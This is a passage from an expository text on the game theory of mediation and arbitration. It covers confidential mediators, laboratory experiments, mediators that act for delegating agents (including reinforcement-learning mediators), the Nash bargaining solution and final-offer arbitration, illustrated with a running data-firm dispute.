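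If the parties tell each other their strength directly, a strong party always learns when its opponent is weak, so *u* must be zero. The honesty constraint then limits *s* to 0.06/0.34 = 3/17, and the share of peaceful outcomes drops to 79%. Even this figure overstates what direct talk alone can achieve, because Hörner and colleagues let the parties use a public lottery to decide whether their talks fail.

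A gain of six or seven percentage points is worth having, but with these values of *p* and θ, a confidential mediator beats open talk only when between about 41% and 58% of parties are strong. When strong parties are rarer, the best plan involves hiding nothing, so open talk does just as well. When they are more common, a strong party already expects a strong opponent often enough to accept half without help. The range widens when fighting is more destructive. If a fight destroyed 30% of the prize instead of 20%, the mediator would beat open talk at every share of strong parties for which an even split doesn't already settle the dispute.

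### Why some talks have to fail

The mediator sometimes deliberately lets two parties that both claim to be strong fight, because this keeps weak parties from lying. Suppose it always recommended half to two such parties and left the rest of the plan unchanged. A weak party would then expect 0.55 from lying and 0.45 from telling the truth, so every weak party would claim to be strong, and the mediator could no longer learn anything from the reports. A strong party offered half would again have even odds of facing a strong opponent, and it would refuse.

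The breakdowns deter false claims much as a penalty would, but they harm honest parties. Because the deterrent works, nobody lies, and the pairs that end up fighting are honest strong parties who get 0.4 each when both would have accepted 0.5. The best plan allows only as much fighting as is needed to keep the reports honest.

A mediator that dislikes fights will find it difficult to carry out its threat to quit. Once both parties have claimed to be strong, a mediator that trusts its own plan knows that both are telling the truth and would accept half, so it is tempted to make one more proposal. If the parties foresee this, weak parties start lying again, and Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting does no better than open talk. They argue that mediators and disputants recognise the value of a credible commitment to walk away. A professional with a reputation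 to protect may be able to make that commitment, and a computer program that follows a published plan may too, provided that nobody can override it when the talks are about to end.

### As effective as an arbitrator

An arbitrator's power to bind the parties seems to be an advantage over a mediator. In the example, the best arbitration plan awards a strong party 0.597 when its opponent is weak. The strong party would refuse this award if it could, because by then it knows it would get 0.64 by fighting.

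The mediator also gives the strong party 0.597 on average, recommending 0.64 in 34 out of 49 such cases and half in the other 15. The strong party is willing to accept either settlement. Both plans settle three in seven of the disputes between strong parties and all the others, so both achieve peace in 86% of disputes. Hörner and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, the power to enforce adds nothing to what a confidential mediator can achieve.

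Under either plan, a strong party expects 0.52, the same as it would expect from fighting. A weak party expects 0.45 instead of 0.28, so the whole gain from avoiding fights goes to weak parties.

The result is surprising, but its arbitrator is unusual because it too must leave four in seven strong pairs to fight. Arbitrators in commercial disputes normally decide every case they accept, but in this model an arbitrator who always imposed a settlement would get no cases. With fighting ruled out, a weak party and a strong party that made the same claim would receive the same award. Both would therefore make whichever claim brought the best award, and both would expect half on average. A strong party expects 0.52 from fighting, so it would refuse arbitration.

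This argument assumes that each party already knows its strength when it decides whether to take part. Two firms that write an arbitration clause into their contract don't yet know who will have the better case. An arbitrator who always decides gives each of them 0.5 on average, compared with 0.486 under the best mediator, so both would sign. An arbitrator can also read the order and the log, whereas the third party in the model learns only what the parties choose to report. The equivalence applies best to disputes that have already begun and that depend on something nobody can verify.

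It also assumes that the mediator is neutral, has no information of its own, cares only about preventing fights, and can't offer rewards or make threats. States such as the US don't fit that description when they mediate, but Hörner and colleagues point out that single states make up less than a third of the mediators in international conflicts.

A mediator's usefulness also depends on what kind of information is private. In 2010 Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay studied a similar model in which each side privately knew its own cost of fighting, and they found that a mediator had no advantage over direct talk. Whether the data firm has a convincing log affects what the retailer can win in court, so the retailer's decision depends on what it believes about the log. The data firm's reluctance to pay lawyers doesn't change what a judge would award, so a mediator gains little by hiding it.

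Binding power can be more useful when only one party has private information. In 2009, Maria Goltsman, Johannes Hörner, Gregory Pavlov and Francesco Squintani compared mediation with arbitration in a setting where an informed party sends messages to an uninformed one, which then decides. To see why enforcement might matter, suppose the data firm knows how many hours a list needs and would always like to bill for two more. If both firms have agreed to a binding rule that the retailer pays for the hours the data firm reports, up to a ceiling, the bill is slightly too high but still rises and falls with the work. A mediator can only recommend paying that bill. The retailer would take two hours off any such recommendation, and a data firm that expected this would add two more to its report.

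### A laboratory test of the best plan

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested the model with 144 participants, most of them students in New York. Pairs divided 100 points. If they failed to agree, only 70 points remained. A strong player facing a weak one took all 70, and players of equal strength got 35 each. In half of the sessions each player had a one in two chance of being strong, and in the other half a one in three chance. Players changed partners and drew a new strength every round.

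Everyone played under three arrangements. In direct talks, the two players sent each other a message about their strength, and then each demanded 30, 50 or 70 points or walked out. Demands totaling more than 100 led to conflict. With a computer mediator, they sent their messages to a program that followed the best plan in the theory, and this plan stayed on display throughout. With a human mediator, they sent their messages to another participant, who could recommend anything.

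When half the players were strong, the program recommended a 50–50 split if both players claimed to be weak. If one claimed to be strong and the other weak, it recommended a 70–30 split five times in eight and an even split otherwise. If both claimed to be strong, it recommended an even split half the time and made no proposal the other half. When only a third of the players were strong, its proposals did not conceal what the players had claimed. It recommended 70–30 for unequal pairs three times in four and made no proposal otherwise, and it never made a proposal when both players claimed to be strong.

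| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory, computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half strong: weak players who admitted it** | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| **Half strong: peaceful outcomes** | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **A third strong: weak players who admitted it** | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| **A third strong: peaceful outcomes** | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponent, which confirmed the theory's prediction about candour. But peace was no more frequent with the computer than in direct talks, and it was somewhat less frequent with human mediators.

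Casella and colleagues trace much of the problem to the even split. In the sessions where half the players were strong, a strong player should accept 50 points only if the chance of facing a strong opponent is at least 4/7 (57.1%). If everyone reports honestly, that chance is exactly 4/7. The best plan leaves no margin because a plan with any margin would settle fewer disputes than the theory allows.

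So even a little lying upsets it. Suppose one weak player in ten claims to be strong. A strong player offered 50 then faces a strong opponent only 56.3% of the time and does better to refuse. Other strong players can work this out too, and if they also refuse, only weak opponents accept an even split, which makes refusing even more attractive. If every strong player refuses, the rate of peace falls from 87.5% to 56%, even if all reports are honest. In the experiment, strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of the even splits they were offered. Weak players who claimed to be strong also increased conflict, because their claims made the computer walk out more often.

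The fragility of the even split can't explain the results of the other sessions, in which the computer's plan concealed nothing. There, weak players' false claims again caused the computer to end the mediation, and nearly a third of strong players' messages did not truthfully report strength. Strong players who posed as weak usually rejected the offer that followed. They lost nothing by rejecting it, since a strong player gets 70 points from a weak opponent with or without a fight. Casella and colleagues suggest that some may have preferred to trigger the conflict themselves rather than leave it to the computer.

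Most mistakes reduced a player's earnings only slightly. More than 90% of strong players and 64% of weak ones earned within 5% of the most they could have, given how the others played. Players had little reason to correct these errors, but together the errors produced a lot of conflict.

As the theory predicts, the human mediators had trouble walking out. A mediator earned 60 points for an accepted proposal, 40 for walking out and 20 for a rejected proposal. When both players claimed to be strong, the best plan was to walk out half the time in one set of sessions and every time in the other. Casella and colleagues report that the human mediators walked out about 36% and 50% of the time, respectively. These mediators were untrained students who met a different pair in every round and had no reputation to build, so the result is weak evidence about how professionals would behave.

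This experiment tested only one confidential mediation plan, designed to be the best possible for parties who never make mistakes, so it is too narrow to show that confidential mediation doesn't work. Casella and colleagues propose trying a plan under which honesty and acceptance are each clearly the better choice. Such a plan is possible in the example with a prize of 1. If the mediator gives an even split to a fifth of unequal pairs and a third of strong pairs, a strong party offered half faces a strong opponent 62.5% of the time, above the 58.3% needed to make accepting worthwhile. Honesty also becomes slightly better than lying. The share of disputes that end peacefully drops from 86% to 83%, which is still higher than the 79% for open talk. A mediator who expects some lying should probably accept that drop.

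Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim had somewhat better results in a simpler experiment, which Casella and colleagues summarise. Only one player had private information, and the mediator deliberately garbled some of that player's messages. Players told the truth more often with the mediator and earned moderately more, though less than the theory predicted.

### Trust, and the mediator who only wants peace

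The parties' trust in the mediator may matter more than the details of its plan. In *When Does Mediation Work?*, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux had pairs of participants perform a task and then bargain. Their relative performance determined what each would get without an agreement, but nobody could be sure whether a better performance came from effort or luck. Some pairs bargained alone, while others received a mediator's recommendation, a mediator's view of what was fair, or a combined recommendation from several mediators.

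None of these raised the overall rate of agreement or reliably made agreements faster or fairer. But participants who trusted the mediator reached more agreements, and reached them sooner, than pairs without a mediator. The effect was clearest with the combined recommendation. Brunetti and colleagues call these results preliminary. People who trust mediators may be more agreeable in general, in which case they would have settled more often anyway.

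In 2003, the political scientist Andrew Kydd raised a related problem about mediators who have their own information. Suppose a mediator knows that the opponent is strong and says so to a strong party. If the party believes it, the party will accept half, because fighting would bring only 0.4. But a mediator who cares only about peace would say the same about a weak opponent, so the party has no reason to believe the warning. A mediator biased towards the party would be more credible. It would want the party to fight a weak opponent for 0.64, so it would advise settling for half only when the opponent was strong.

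Hörner and colleagues accept that some bias may help when the mediator has to pass on independent knowledge, but their own mediator has none. A strong party accepts half because it knows the plan and can work out how often the opponent is strong when the mediator recommends an even split, so it doesn't need to trust the mediator's word. This is a good reply if the mediator sticks to the plan. A mediator who secretly recommended half to every pair would be in the same position as Kydd's, since the recommendation would again carry no information.

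People may be less suspicious than this reasoning assumes. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2017), a third party with private information and a stake in the outcome could send a public message to two players in conflict. Hawkish messages made the players more aggressive and dovish ones made them less so, largely regardless of what the third party stood to gain. But the third parties didn't use their messages strategically, so the players had less reason to be suspicious than they would with a skilled manipulator.

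### Arming before the talks

The discussion so far has treated each party's strength as a matter of luck. In practice a state can buy weapons and a firm can hire better lawyers, and the prospect of an easy settlement may encourage them to do so. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2017), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, describe a destructive fight as the eventual punishment for arming and entering a dispute, which an institution that prevents fights makes milder.

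In their model, each party secretly decides whether to pay for strength before any talks. That decision depends on how much better off a strong party is than a weak one. The table shows this difference for the running example, in which half of all parties are strong. In the row without talks, each side names the share it wants. They fight if the two demands together exceed the prize, and otherwise divide anything left over equally.

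| | Peaceful outcomes | A strong party expects | A weak party expects | Advantage of being strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No talks** | 75% | 0.520 | 0.430 | 0.090 |
| **Open talks** | 79% | 0.529 | 0.430 | 0.099 |
| **Confidential mediator** | 86% | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.069 |

Open talks prevent some fights between strong parties, and the strong parties keep the benefit. If arming cost 0.095, it would be worthwhile only when open talks were available. As more parties arm, more disputes involve two strong parties. Meirowitz and colleagues find that, unless arming is very cheap or very expensive, this effect is large enough to cause more war overall than if nobody had supported talks.

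The confidential mediator instead discourages arming. To keep weak parties honest, it has to limit what they could gain by posing as strong, which also reduces what a party gains by becoming strong. When arming costs 0.095, or even 0.08, it is no longer worthwhile. Meirowitz and colleagues show that, among third parties with no money to hand out and no inside knowledge, a mediator who aims only to settle the current dispute still gives the best incentives against arming.

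For two firms in a contract dispute, this is an argument against open settlement talks that reward whichever firm has spent more preparing for a lawsuit. It is a weaker argument for a confidential mediator. The lower reward for arming depends on strong parties accepting even splits without knowing whom they face, and in the laboratory many refused. Casella and colleagues note this weakness and advise caution about relying on a confidential mediator to discourage arming.

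## Mediators who act for the parties

In the laboratory, many strong players refused the even splits that a mediator recommended. When a mediator acts for the parties instead, those that have delegated their decisions to it no longer have a chance to refuse.

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009). Before anyone chooses, their mediator announces a plan for how it will act for the players who delegate to it. The plan can depend on which players delegate. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, describe such a plan as a contract that every player is free to sign or ignore. The mediator can't forbid an action or demand payments. The theory excludes mediators who can impose unlimited fines. Such a mediator could make any outcome stable, but few real settings have one.

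In the trade over the customer list, such a mediator would need control of the seller's cleaning program and the buyer's payment account.

### A third option in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the mediator will cooperate for both parties if both delegate, and defect for its client if only one does. Each party now has three options. The payoffs are the same as those used earlier, with the buyer's listed first.

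| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects | Seller delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Buyer delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the seller acts for itself, the buyer gets the same from delegating as from defecting, because the mediator defects on the buyer's behalf. If the seller delegates, the buyer gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better. Once both have delegated, a party that leaves gets 1 instead of 2.

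Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, though. A buyer who expects the seller to defect gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it has no reason to switch. If delegating is free, even a small chance that the seller will delegate makes delegating the better choice for the buyer. If the mediator charges a fee of 0.1 whether or not the other side joins, the buyer should delegate only if it thinks the seller is at least 10% likely to do the same.

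A mediator with some money could solve this by promising 0.1 to any party that delegates alone. Delegating would then beat defecting whatever the other side did. Both parties would delegate, so the mediator would never have to pay. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that combining delegation with such promises works in a large class of games at no cost to the mediator.

The mediator must not cooperate for a client whose partner does not delegate. If it did, a party that delegated alone would get 0 and its partner would get 3. Delegating would then be the same as cooperating, and each party would do better by defecting.

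In this game, the mediator can follow the plan knowing only who has delegated. It doesn't have to work out whether a bad delivery was deliberate, which was the main difficulty with punishing defectors. Mistakes also do less lasting damage than under tit-for-tat, where a single mistake started a cycle of retaliation. If the seller's message to the mediator gets lost and both sides end up defecting, each loses 1 in that round, and both can delegate again in the next.

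### Groups that leave together

In larger groups, a Nash equilibrium does not rule out several clients leaving the mediator together. In 1959, the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter standard, the strong equilibrium, in which no group can change its members' choices in a way that makes every member better off. If everyone delegating to the mediator meets this standard, it is a strong mediated equilibrium.

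Suppose three traders each choose platform A or platform B. If all three choose the same one, they share a prize of 1 equally. If only two do, those two get half each and the third gets nothing. A mediator could put all three on platform A, so that each gets a third. If one trader leaves the mediator and chooses alone, the mediator can put the other two on the other platform, and the trader who left gets nothing.

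Two traders who leave together are harder to stop than one who leaves alone. If the mediator knows only that they have left, it has to guess which platform they chose. The traders can choose the platform the mediator is less likely to guess, so each gets half at least half of the time and a third otherwise. Each therefore averages at least 5/12, which is more than the third they would get by staying. If the mediator can see their choice before it acts, it can send its remaining client to the same platform, and the two traders gain nothing by leaving.

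Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in any symmetric game, where all players are in the same position, a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff without giving any single player a reason to leave. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, shows that some mediators can secure fair and efficient outcomes without giving any group of players a reason to leave. This holds in a very wide class of games, including every game in which all players have the same options and those who choose the same option get the same payoff. The mediator must see everyone's actions, and it secures the outcome that is best for the worst-off player.

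Results from the prisoner's dilemma may not carry over to other games. With the payoffs above, joint delegation meets a stricter standard than strong equilibrium, because whatever everyone else does, no group has a joint alternative that is better for all its members. But Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz argue that the prisoner's dilemma is essentially the only game where a mediator who knows only who has delegated can achieve this.

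Mediators also achieve less when the players differ. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues studied players who each have a computing job to run and want to avoid crowded machines. If all the jobs are the same size, a mediator can achieve the lowest possible total delay. With two jobs of different sizes and two machines whose delay rises in proportion to their load, the best plan that both players would join can leave the average delay, weighted by job size, 21% above the minimum. This is because the player with the worse position under the ideal arrangement would refuse to delegate.

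### Learning a plan by trial and error

The theory assumes that the mediator knows the game well enough to write a good plan. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev tried to have the mediator learn a plan instead. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. They trained the mediator alongside agents that were trained to maximise only their own rewards.

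At first, the mediator's only reward was its clients' total payoff. This was enough in a two-party prisoner's dilemma, where the agents delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate 98% of the time when both agents delegated and about 1% when only one did.

It was not enough in a public goods game with three agents. Each agent could keep or contribute one unit, and the game doubled the contributions and divided them equally among all three. Compared with a round in which nobody contributes, each agent gains 1 if all three contribute. If only two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3.

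A mediator that maximizes only its clients' total payoff will contribute for them whenever it has at least two. The third agent therefore stays out, because it gets 4/3 by staying out and would get only 1 by joining. The other two remain, because if either left, the mediator would stop contributing and both would get nothing. The trained mediator did end up with two clients and one free rider.

To prevent this, the researchers added two constraints. Let *V*ᵢ(*C*) be the payoff agent *i* can expect when the set of clients is *C*. On average over the sets of clients that tend to form, the mediator should satisfy

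*V*ᵢ(*C*) ≥ *V*ᵢ(*C* without *i*) for each client, and

*V*ᵢ(*C* with *i*) ≥ *V*ᵢ(*C*) for each outsider.

Under the constraint for clients, joining must be worthwhile. Under the constraint for outsiders, staying out must not be more profitable than joining.

Checking these conditions requires an estimate of what would have happened with a different set of clients, so the researchers trained part of the mediator to predict every agent's payoff for any set. When a constraint fails, the training procedure gives it more weight. In choosing an action for client *i*, the mediator ends up maximising

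(total payoff of clients) + λᵢ × (payoff of client *i*) − (weighted payoffs of outsiders),

where λᵢ is the weight on the client's constraint. The minus sign means that the mediator treats an outsider's gain as a cost.

In the three-agent game, if the mediator contributes for two clients with probability *s*, the outsider's expected reward is 4*s*/3. Joining is at least as good for the outsider when 4*s*/3 ≤ 1, so the best plan is to set *s* to 3/4, the highest value that meets this condition. The trained mediator contributed with probability 0.774, compared with 0.993 when it was trained only on its clients' total reward.

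The table shows average rewards in this game and two larger ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how often agents delegated.

| Number of agents | Reward, no mediator | Reward, clients' total only | Reward, with constraints | Delegation, clients' total only | Delegation, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 | 66% | 92% |
| **10** | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 | 16% | 96% |
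| **25** | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 | 12% | 93% |

The constraints mattered more in the larger groups. With ten agents, contributions were again doubled but split ten ways, so clients gained from contributing together only if there were at least six of them. The mediator without constraints averaged fewer than two clients, so it almost never contributed.

The constraint for clients matters when the highest total comes at one party's expense. In a modified prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation brought 2 each, but the second party could give up its whole payoff so that the first got 5. The mediator without constraints chose this sacrifice because it raised the total from 4 to 5, and the second party almost never delegated. With the constraints, the trained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%, and both parties delegated more than 98% of the time.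 The total payoff was about 4.35, close to 4.5, the most a mediator can achieve without driving the second party away.

How long a delegation lasts also matters. In a public goods game with three agents and ten turns, the mediator with constraints achieved a reward of 0.478 when agents could join or leave every turn and 0.986 when they had to decide once for all ten turns. A longer commitment lets a mediator offset a loss at one stage with a gain at another. In a two-round test, the first party lost 1 from cooperation in the opening round and gained 2 from it in the next, while mutual defection brought nothing in either. That party delegated about 1% of the time in the opening round when it could decide round by round, but 99% of the time when one decision covered both rounds. Two firms could delegate for a whole contract instead of for each delivery, though each would then be unable to withdraw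 when a particular delivery went against it.

These early results come from small games in which the researchers already knew the best outcome. The researchers did not compare their mediator with other methods of producing cooperation, and they relied on central control to ensure that an agent that delegated actually gave up its decision. When agents belong to separate firms, a seller's agent might claim to have delegated while keeping control of the work. Tewolde and colleagues have since tested this kind of mediator with language models, again in small games.

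### Protecting a client or punishing an outsider

An acting mediator's plan covers what happens to those who stay out, so it may involve punishment even though nobody loses anything when everyone delegates. Davis and colleagues call this part of the plan a threat to punish anyone who leaves. Ivanov and his co-authors deny that their mediator punishes outsiders, arguing that its clients merely cooperate less often when someone stays out. Yet they write in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the policy the mediator learned for larger groups "punishes free-riding".

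In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator that defects for a lone client is better described as protecting the client than as punishing the outsider. Defecting raises the client's payoff from 0 to 1, so the client would want it even without caring about deterrence. The outsider gets 1 instead of the 3 it could have got by exploiting the client, but it would also have got 1 without a mediator.

In the three-agent public goods game, the mediator gives up some of its clients' immediate payoff to reduce the outsider's. By contributing only three-quarters of the time instead of always, it lowers each of its two clients' payoffs from 1/3 to 1/4 and the outsider's from 4/3 to 1. The outsider still does much better than it would without a mediator, when nobody contributes and everyone gets 0, so the mediator is only withholding part of a benefit.

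An example from Davis and colleagues is closer to a sanction. Suppose ten people each have a job to run. A slow machine always causes a delay of 1.1. A fast machine causes no delay unless all ten use it, in which case each waits 1. The fast machine is always the better choice for an individual, so everyone uses it and waits 1. A mediator acting for all ten can send one randomly chosen job to the slow machine, which cuts each person's expected delay to 0.11.

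If one person stays out, the mediator sends the other nine jobs to the fast machine, and everyone, including the outsider, waits at least 1. The nine clients could have cut their average delay to about 0.12 by sending one of their own jobs to the slow machine, but the mediator makes them wait longer so that the outsider doesn't gain by staying out. If it always did what was best for its remaining clients, an outsider would have no delay at all, and people would keep leaving until only two clients were left to take turns on the slow machine.

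When a group punishes someone, its members can leave the burden of punishing to one another. The mediator avoids this problem among its clients by announcing the threat in advance, because they have all handed over their decisions before it punishes anyone for staying out. But an agent that expects others to stay out can avoid the burden by staying out too. This second-order free riding, which occurs when agents decide whether to delegate, can prevent a punishing mediator from ever attracting enough clients.

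### A mediator without the threat

McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, argue that the threat does too much harm when agents are still learning. It does no harm if everyone delegates, but in large groups someone usually doesn't. If 25 agents each independently delegate 93% of the time, all of them delegate in fewer than one round in five.

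Their alternative is a mediator that looks for a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Each agent tells the mediator what it would do on its own and whether it wants to delegate. If at least two agents delegate, the mediator calculates what each agent would get from the submitted actions. It then looks for the actions that give its clients the highest total payoff without leaving any client worse off than under the submitted actions.

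In the prisoner's dilemma, each party can submit "defect" and delegate. If both delegate, the mediator raises their payoffs from 1 each to 2 each. If only one delegates, both submitted actions stand, so a party that stays out and defects gets 1. The incentives are the same as under the punishing plan, but the mediator has no separate rule for outsiders because its client falls back on the action it submitted.

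McAleer and colleagues proved that, in any two-player game, delegating an action to this mediator is never worse than taking the action directly. They then compared it with a punishing mediator, which lowers the payoffs of players who don't delegate as much as possible. In games with random payoffs, the two mediators did about equally well with two players and two actions, but the punishing mediator did worse as the number of players or actions grew.

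In a simulation based on restaurant reviews from Massachusetts, agents reserved tables at 300 restaurants with limited space. If any agents chose not to use the punishing mediator, it sent all its clients to a restaurant that one of these outsiders had chosen, which made it hard for anyone to get a table there. This is punishment in the ordinary sense, since the outsider could end up worse off than if there had been no mediator. The Pareto mediator instead moved clients to restaurants with free tables that they liked at least as much.

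When the mediator knew the agents' tastes, the Pareto version did almost as well as a central planner that assigned every table. When most of what mattered to the agents was private, it did better than the planner, which often sent agents to restaurants they didn't like. Voluntary delegation helped here because an agent whose tastes the mediator had misjudged could keep its own reservation.

McAleer and colleagues also tested a game in which two agents picked apples that stopped growing if nobody cleaned a nearby river. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and they earned much higher rewards than they did without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator. Early in training, when one agent delegated, the other usually did not, and both suffered as the mediator carried out its threat. The agents therefore learned to avoid the mediator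 before they could reach the equilibrium in which both delegate.

In groups of three or more, however, an agent may do better by not delegating to the Pareto mediator. In the public goods game above, suppose all three agents would contribute nothing on their own. If two of them delegate, the mediator contributes for both, because each then gets 1/3 instead of 0. The third agent gets 4/3 by staying out and 1 by joining, so it free rides, as it did when the mediator considered only its clients' total payoff.

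## How arbitrators decide and how parties bargain beforehand

Unlike a mediator that acts for the parties, an arbitrator can start after the customer list has arrived with duplicates, provided both firms have agreed to accept the decision.

### From the agreement to the award

The firms can make that agreement in the original order or after the dispute starts. It settles which disputes the arbitrator may hear, how the firms will choose the arbitrator, which rules apply and what the arbitrator may order. An arbitrator whose powers cover only refunds can't make the data firm hand over its matching software.

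The retailer then files a claim for the return of its $200, and the data firm files an answer. The data firm can also file its own claim, for instance if the retailer has withheld payment for a different job.

Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, point out that the parties usually have some say in choosing the arbitrator and veto candidates who are predictably biased against them. The remaining arbitrators still make different awards, but nobody can predict whom the differences will favour. Economists therefore often model an award as a random draw from a known distribution.

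Each firm submits its evidence and gets a chance to answer the other's. The evidence here would include the order, the messages that led up to it, the log and the file. The arbitrator may hold a hearing or decide from the documents alone. To decide what "duplicates" meant, the arbitrator would consider the retailer's stated purpose for the list and how data firms usually use the word. If the order covered near-matches, the arbitrator would then work out the loss. If another firm would finish the job for $80, the award would be $80.

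Some arbitrators decide whether a party broke the terms of an agreement, and others decide what the terms should be. In American labour relations, grievance arbitration deals with disputes under an existing contract, while interest arbitration sets the terms of a new one when the union and the employer can't agree. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Bazerman and Farber, 1987) reports that in 1980 about 97% of large private-sector labour contracts provided for grievance arbitration. By 1981, twenty states used interest arbitration for some public employees, mainly to avoid strikes.

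The record of what happened can settle many claims of breach. It is less helpful if the two firms build a dataset together, sell it for far more than they expected and find that their contract doesn't cover the extra money. Neither firm has broken a term, so the arbitrator needs a rule for dividing the gain.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the gains from an agreement between two parties. Each party has a fallback, which is what it would get without an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks.

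Suppose there are 10 units to share, and the parties' fallbacks are 1 and 3. If the first party receives *x*, the second receives 10 − *x*, and the product of their gains is

(*x* − 1)(10 − *x* − 3) = (*x* − 1)(7 − *x*).

The product of the two gains is largest at *x* = 4, halfway between 1 and 7. The first party gets 4 and the second gets 6, so each gains 3 and the product is 9. An even split of 5 each would give gains of 4 and 2, with a product of 8. When both parties value every unit equally, the rule gives each its fallback and divides the rest in half.

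Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, and it treats parties in identical positions identically. The result doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each party's satisfaction, and it doesn't change if a division the rule would not have chosen becomes unavailable. An arbitrator who accepts these conditions has to use Nash's product rule. But the rule takes the fallbacks as given, however the parties came by them. Every extra unit a party could get on its own brings it half a unit more from the arbitrator, so parties have a reason to spend money on better fallbacks, much as they had a reason to arm before mediation.

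The arbitrator must also find out each party's fallback. If the second party claims it could get 5 on its own instead of 3, the award changes to 3 and 7. If the first party also exaggerates its fallback by the same amount, the award returns to 4 and 6. But if the two claim fallbacks of 5 and 6, an arbitrator who believed them would conclude that no division of 10 could benefit both.

Preferences are even harder to check than fallbacks. Nash measured gains by how much the parties value them, and a small firm may care far more about its first unit of gain than about its fifth. If the first party values a gain by its square root, the product of the two parties' values is largest when that party gains 2 and the other gains 4, so the award is 3 and 7. The needier party gets less because it would have accepted less in bargaining to avoid ending up with nothing, which gives it a reason to hide how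 needy it is.

Bolton and Katok give wage schedules as an example of the same difficulty. To set efficient pay for many grades of worker, an arbitrator needs to know in detail what the union and the management each want, and both have strategic reasons to conceal it. Rewarding honesty may not be enough. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* discusses experiments in which bargainers kept misstating their values even though a bonus for settling could make telling the truth each one's best strategy, whatever the other did.

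### Choosing between two final offers

Under conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can make any award. Under final-offer arbitration, each side submits a figure, and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since the 1970s. The United States has also used final-offer arbitration for some disputes over medical bills since 2022 (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, 2024).

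The standard model assumes that the arbitrator privately decides what award would be right and then picks the offer closer to it. If both parties know the arbitrator's figure, both offer it, and the result is the same as under conventional arbitration. Usually, though, they know only which figures are likely.

Let *a* be the buyer's offer and *b* the seller's higher one. The arbitrator picks *a* if the preferred award is below the midpoint, (*a* + *b*)/2. Write *F* for the probability of this and *f* for the density of the preferred award at the midpoint, which measures how likely the arbitrator is to favour figures close to it. The expected award is

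*aF* + *b*(1 − *F*).

Suppose the seller asks for one unit more. It gains that unit whenever the arbitrator picks its offer, which happens with probability 1 − *F*. But the midpoint also rises by half a unit, so the seller's chance of winning falls by about *f*/2, and each loss costs it the whole gap, *b* − *a*. The seller's best offer balances the two effects:

1 − *F* = (*b* − *a*)*f*/2.

By the same reasoning, the buyer's best offer satisfies

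*F* = (*b* − *a*)*f*/2.

The right-hand sides are equal, so *F* must be 1/2. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median *m* of the arbitrator's preferred award, and the gap between them is

*b* − *a* = 1/*f*(*m*).

Trainor's *Final-Offer Arbitration* gives this derivation in full. The result goes back to Henry Farber's 1980 work and to Brams and Merrill's *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983).

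If the arbitrator's preferred figure follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gap between the parties' offers is σ√(2π), or about 2.5σ. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the buyer offers about 87.5 and the seller asks for about 112.5. If the arbitrator is equally likely to prefer any figure within some range, the parties submit the two ends of the range. Brams and Merrill concluded that final-offer arbitration may fail at its main purpose, which was to bring the parties' offers together. According to a 1985 reply to their paper, final-offer arbitration can work very well if the arbitrator behaves differently from the one in their model.

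A party whose offer is more extreme than the one that would serve it best loses more often than it should. Trainor describes three corporate tax disputes between the United States and Canada from 2010 to 2012, in which a panel had to choose one country's figure. Canada lost all three, and tax experts from both countries blamed its excessive claims.

Final-offer arbitration is riskier than conventional arbitration in the example with a mean of 100. The award is either 12.5 above or 12.5 below the mean, so its standard deviation is 12.5, compared with 10 when the arbitrator can choose any figure. But parties who dislike risk make more moderate offers. If they offered 92 and 108, the standard deviation would be 8, and conventional arbitration would be riskier. The theory therefore doesn't determine which procedure gives cautious parties more reason to reach their own agreement.

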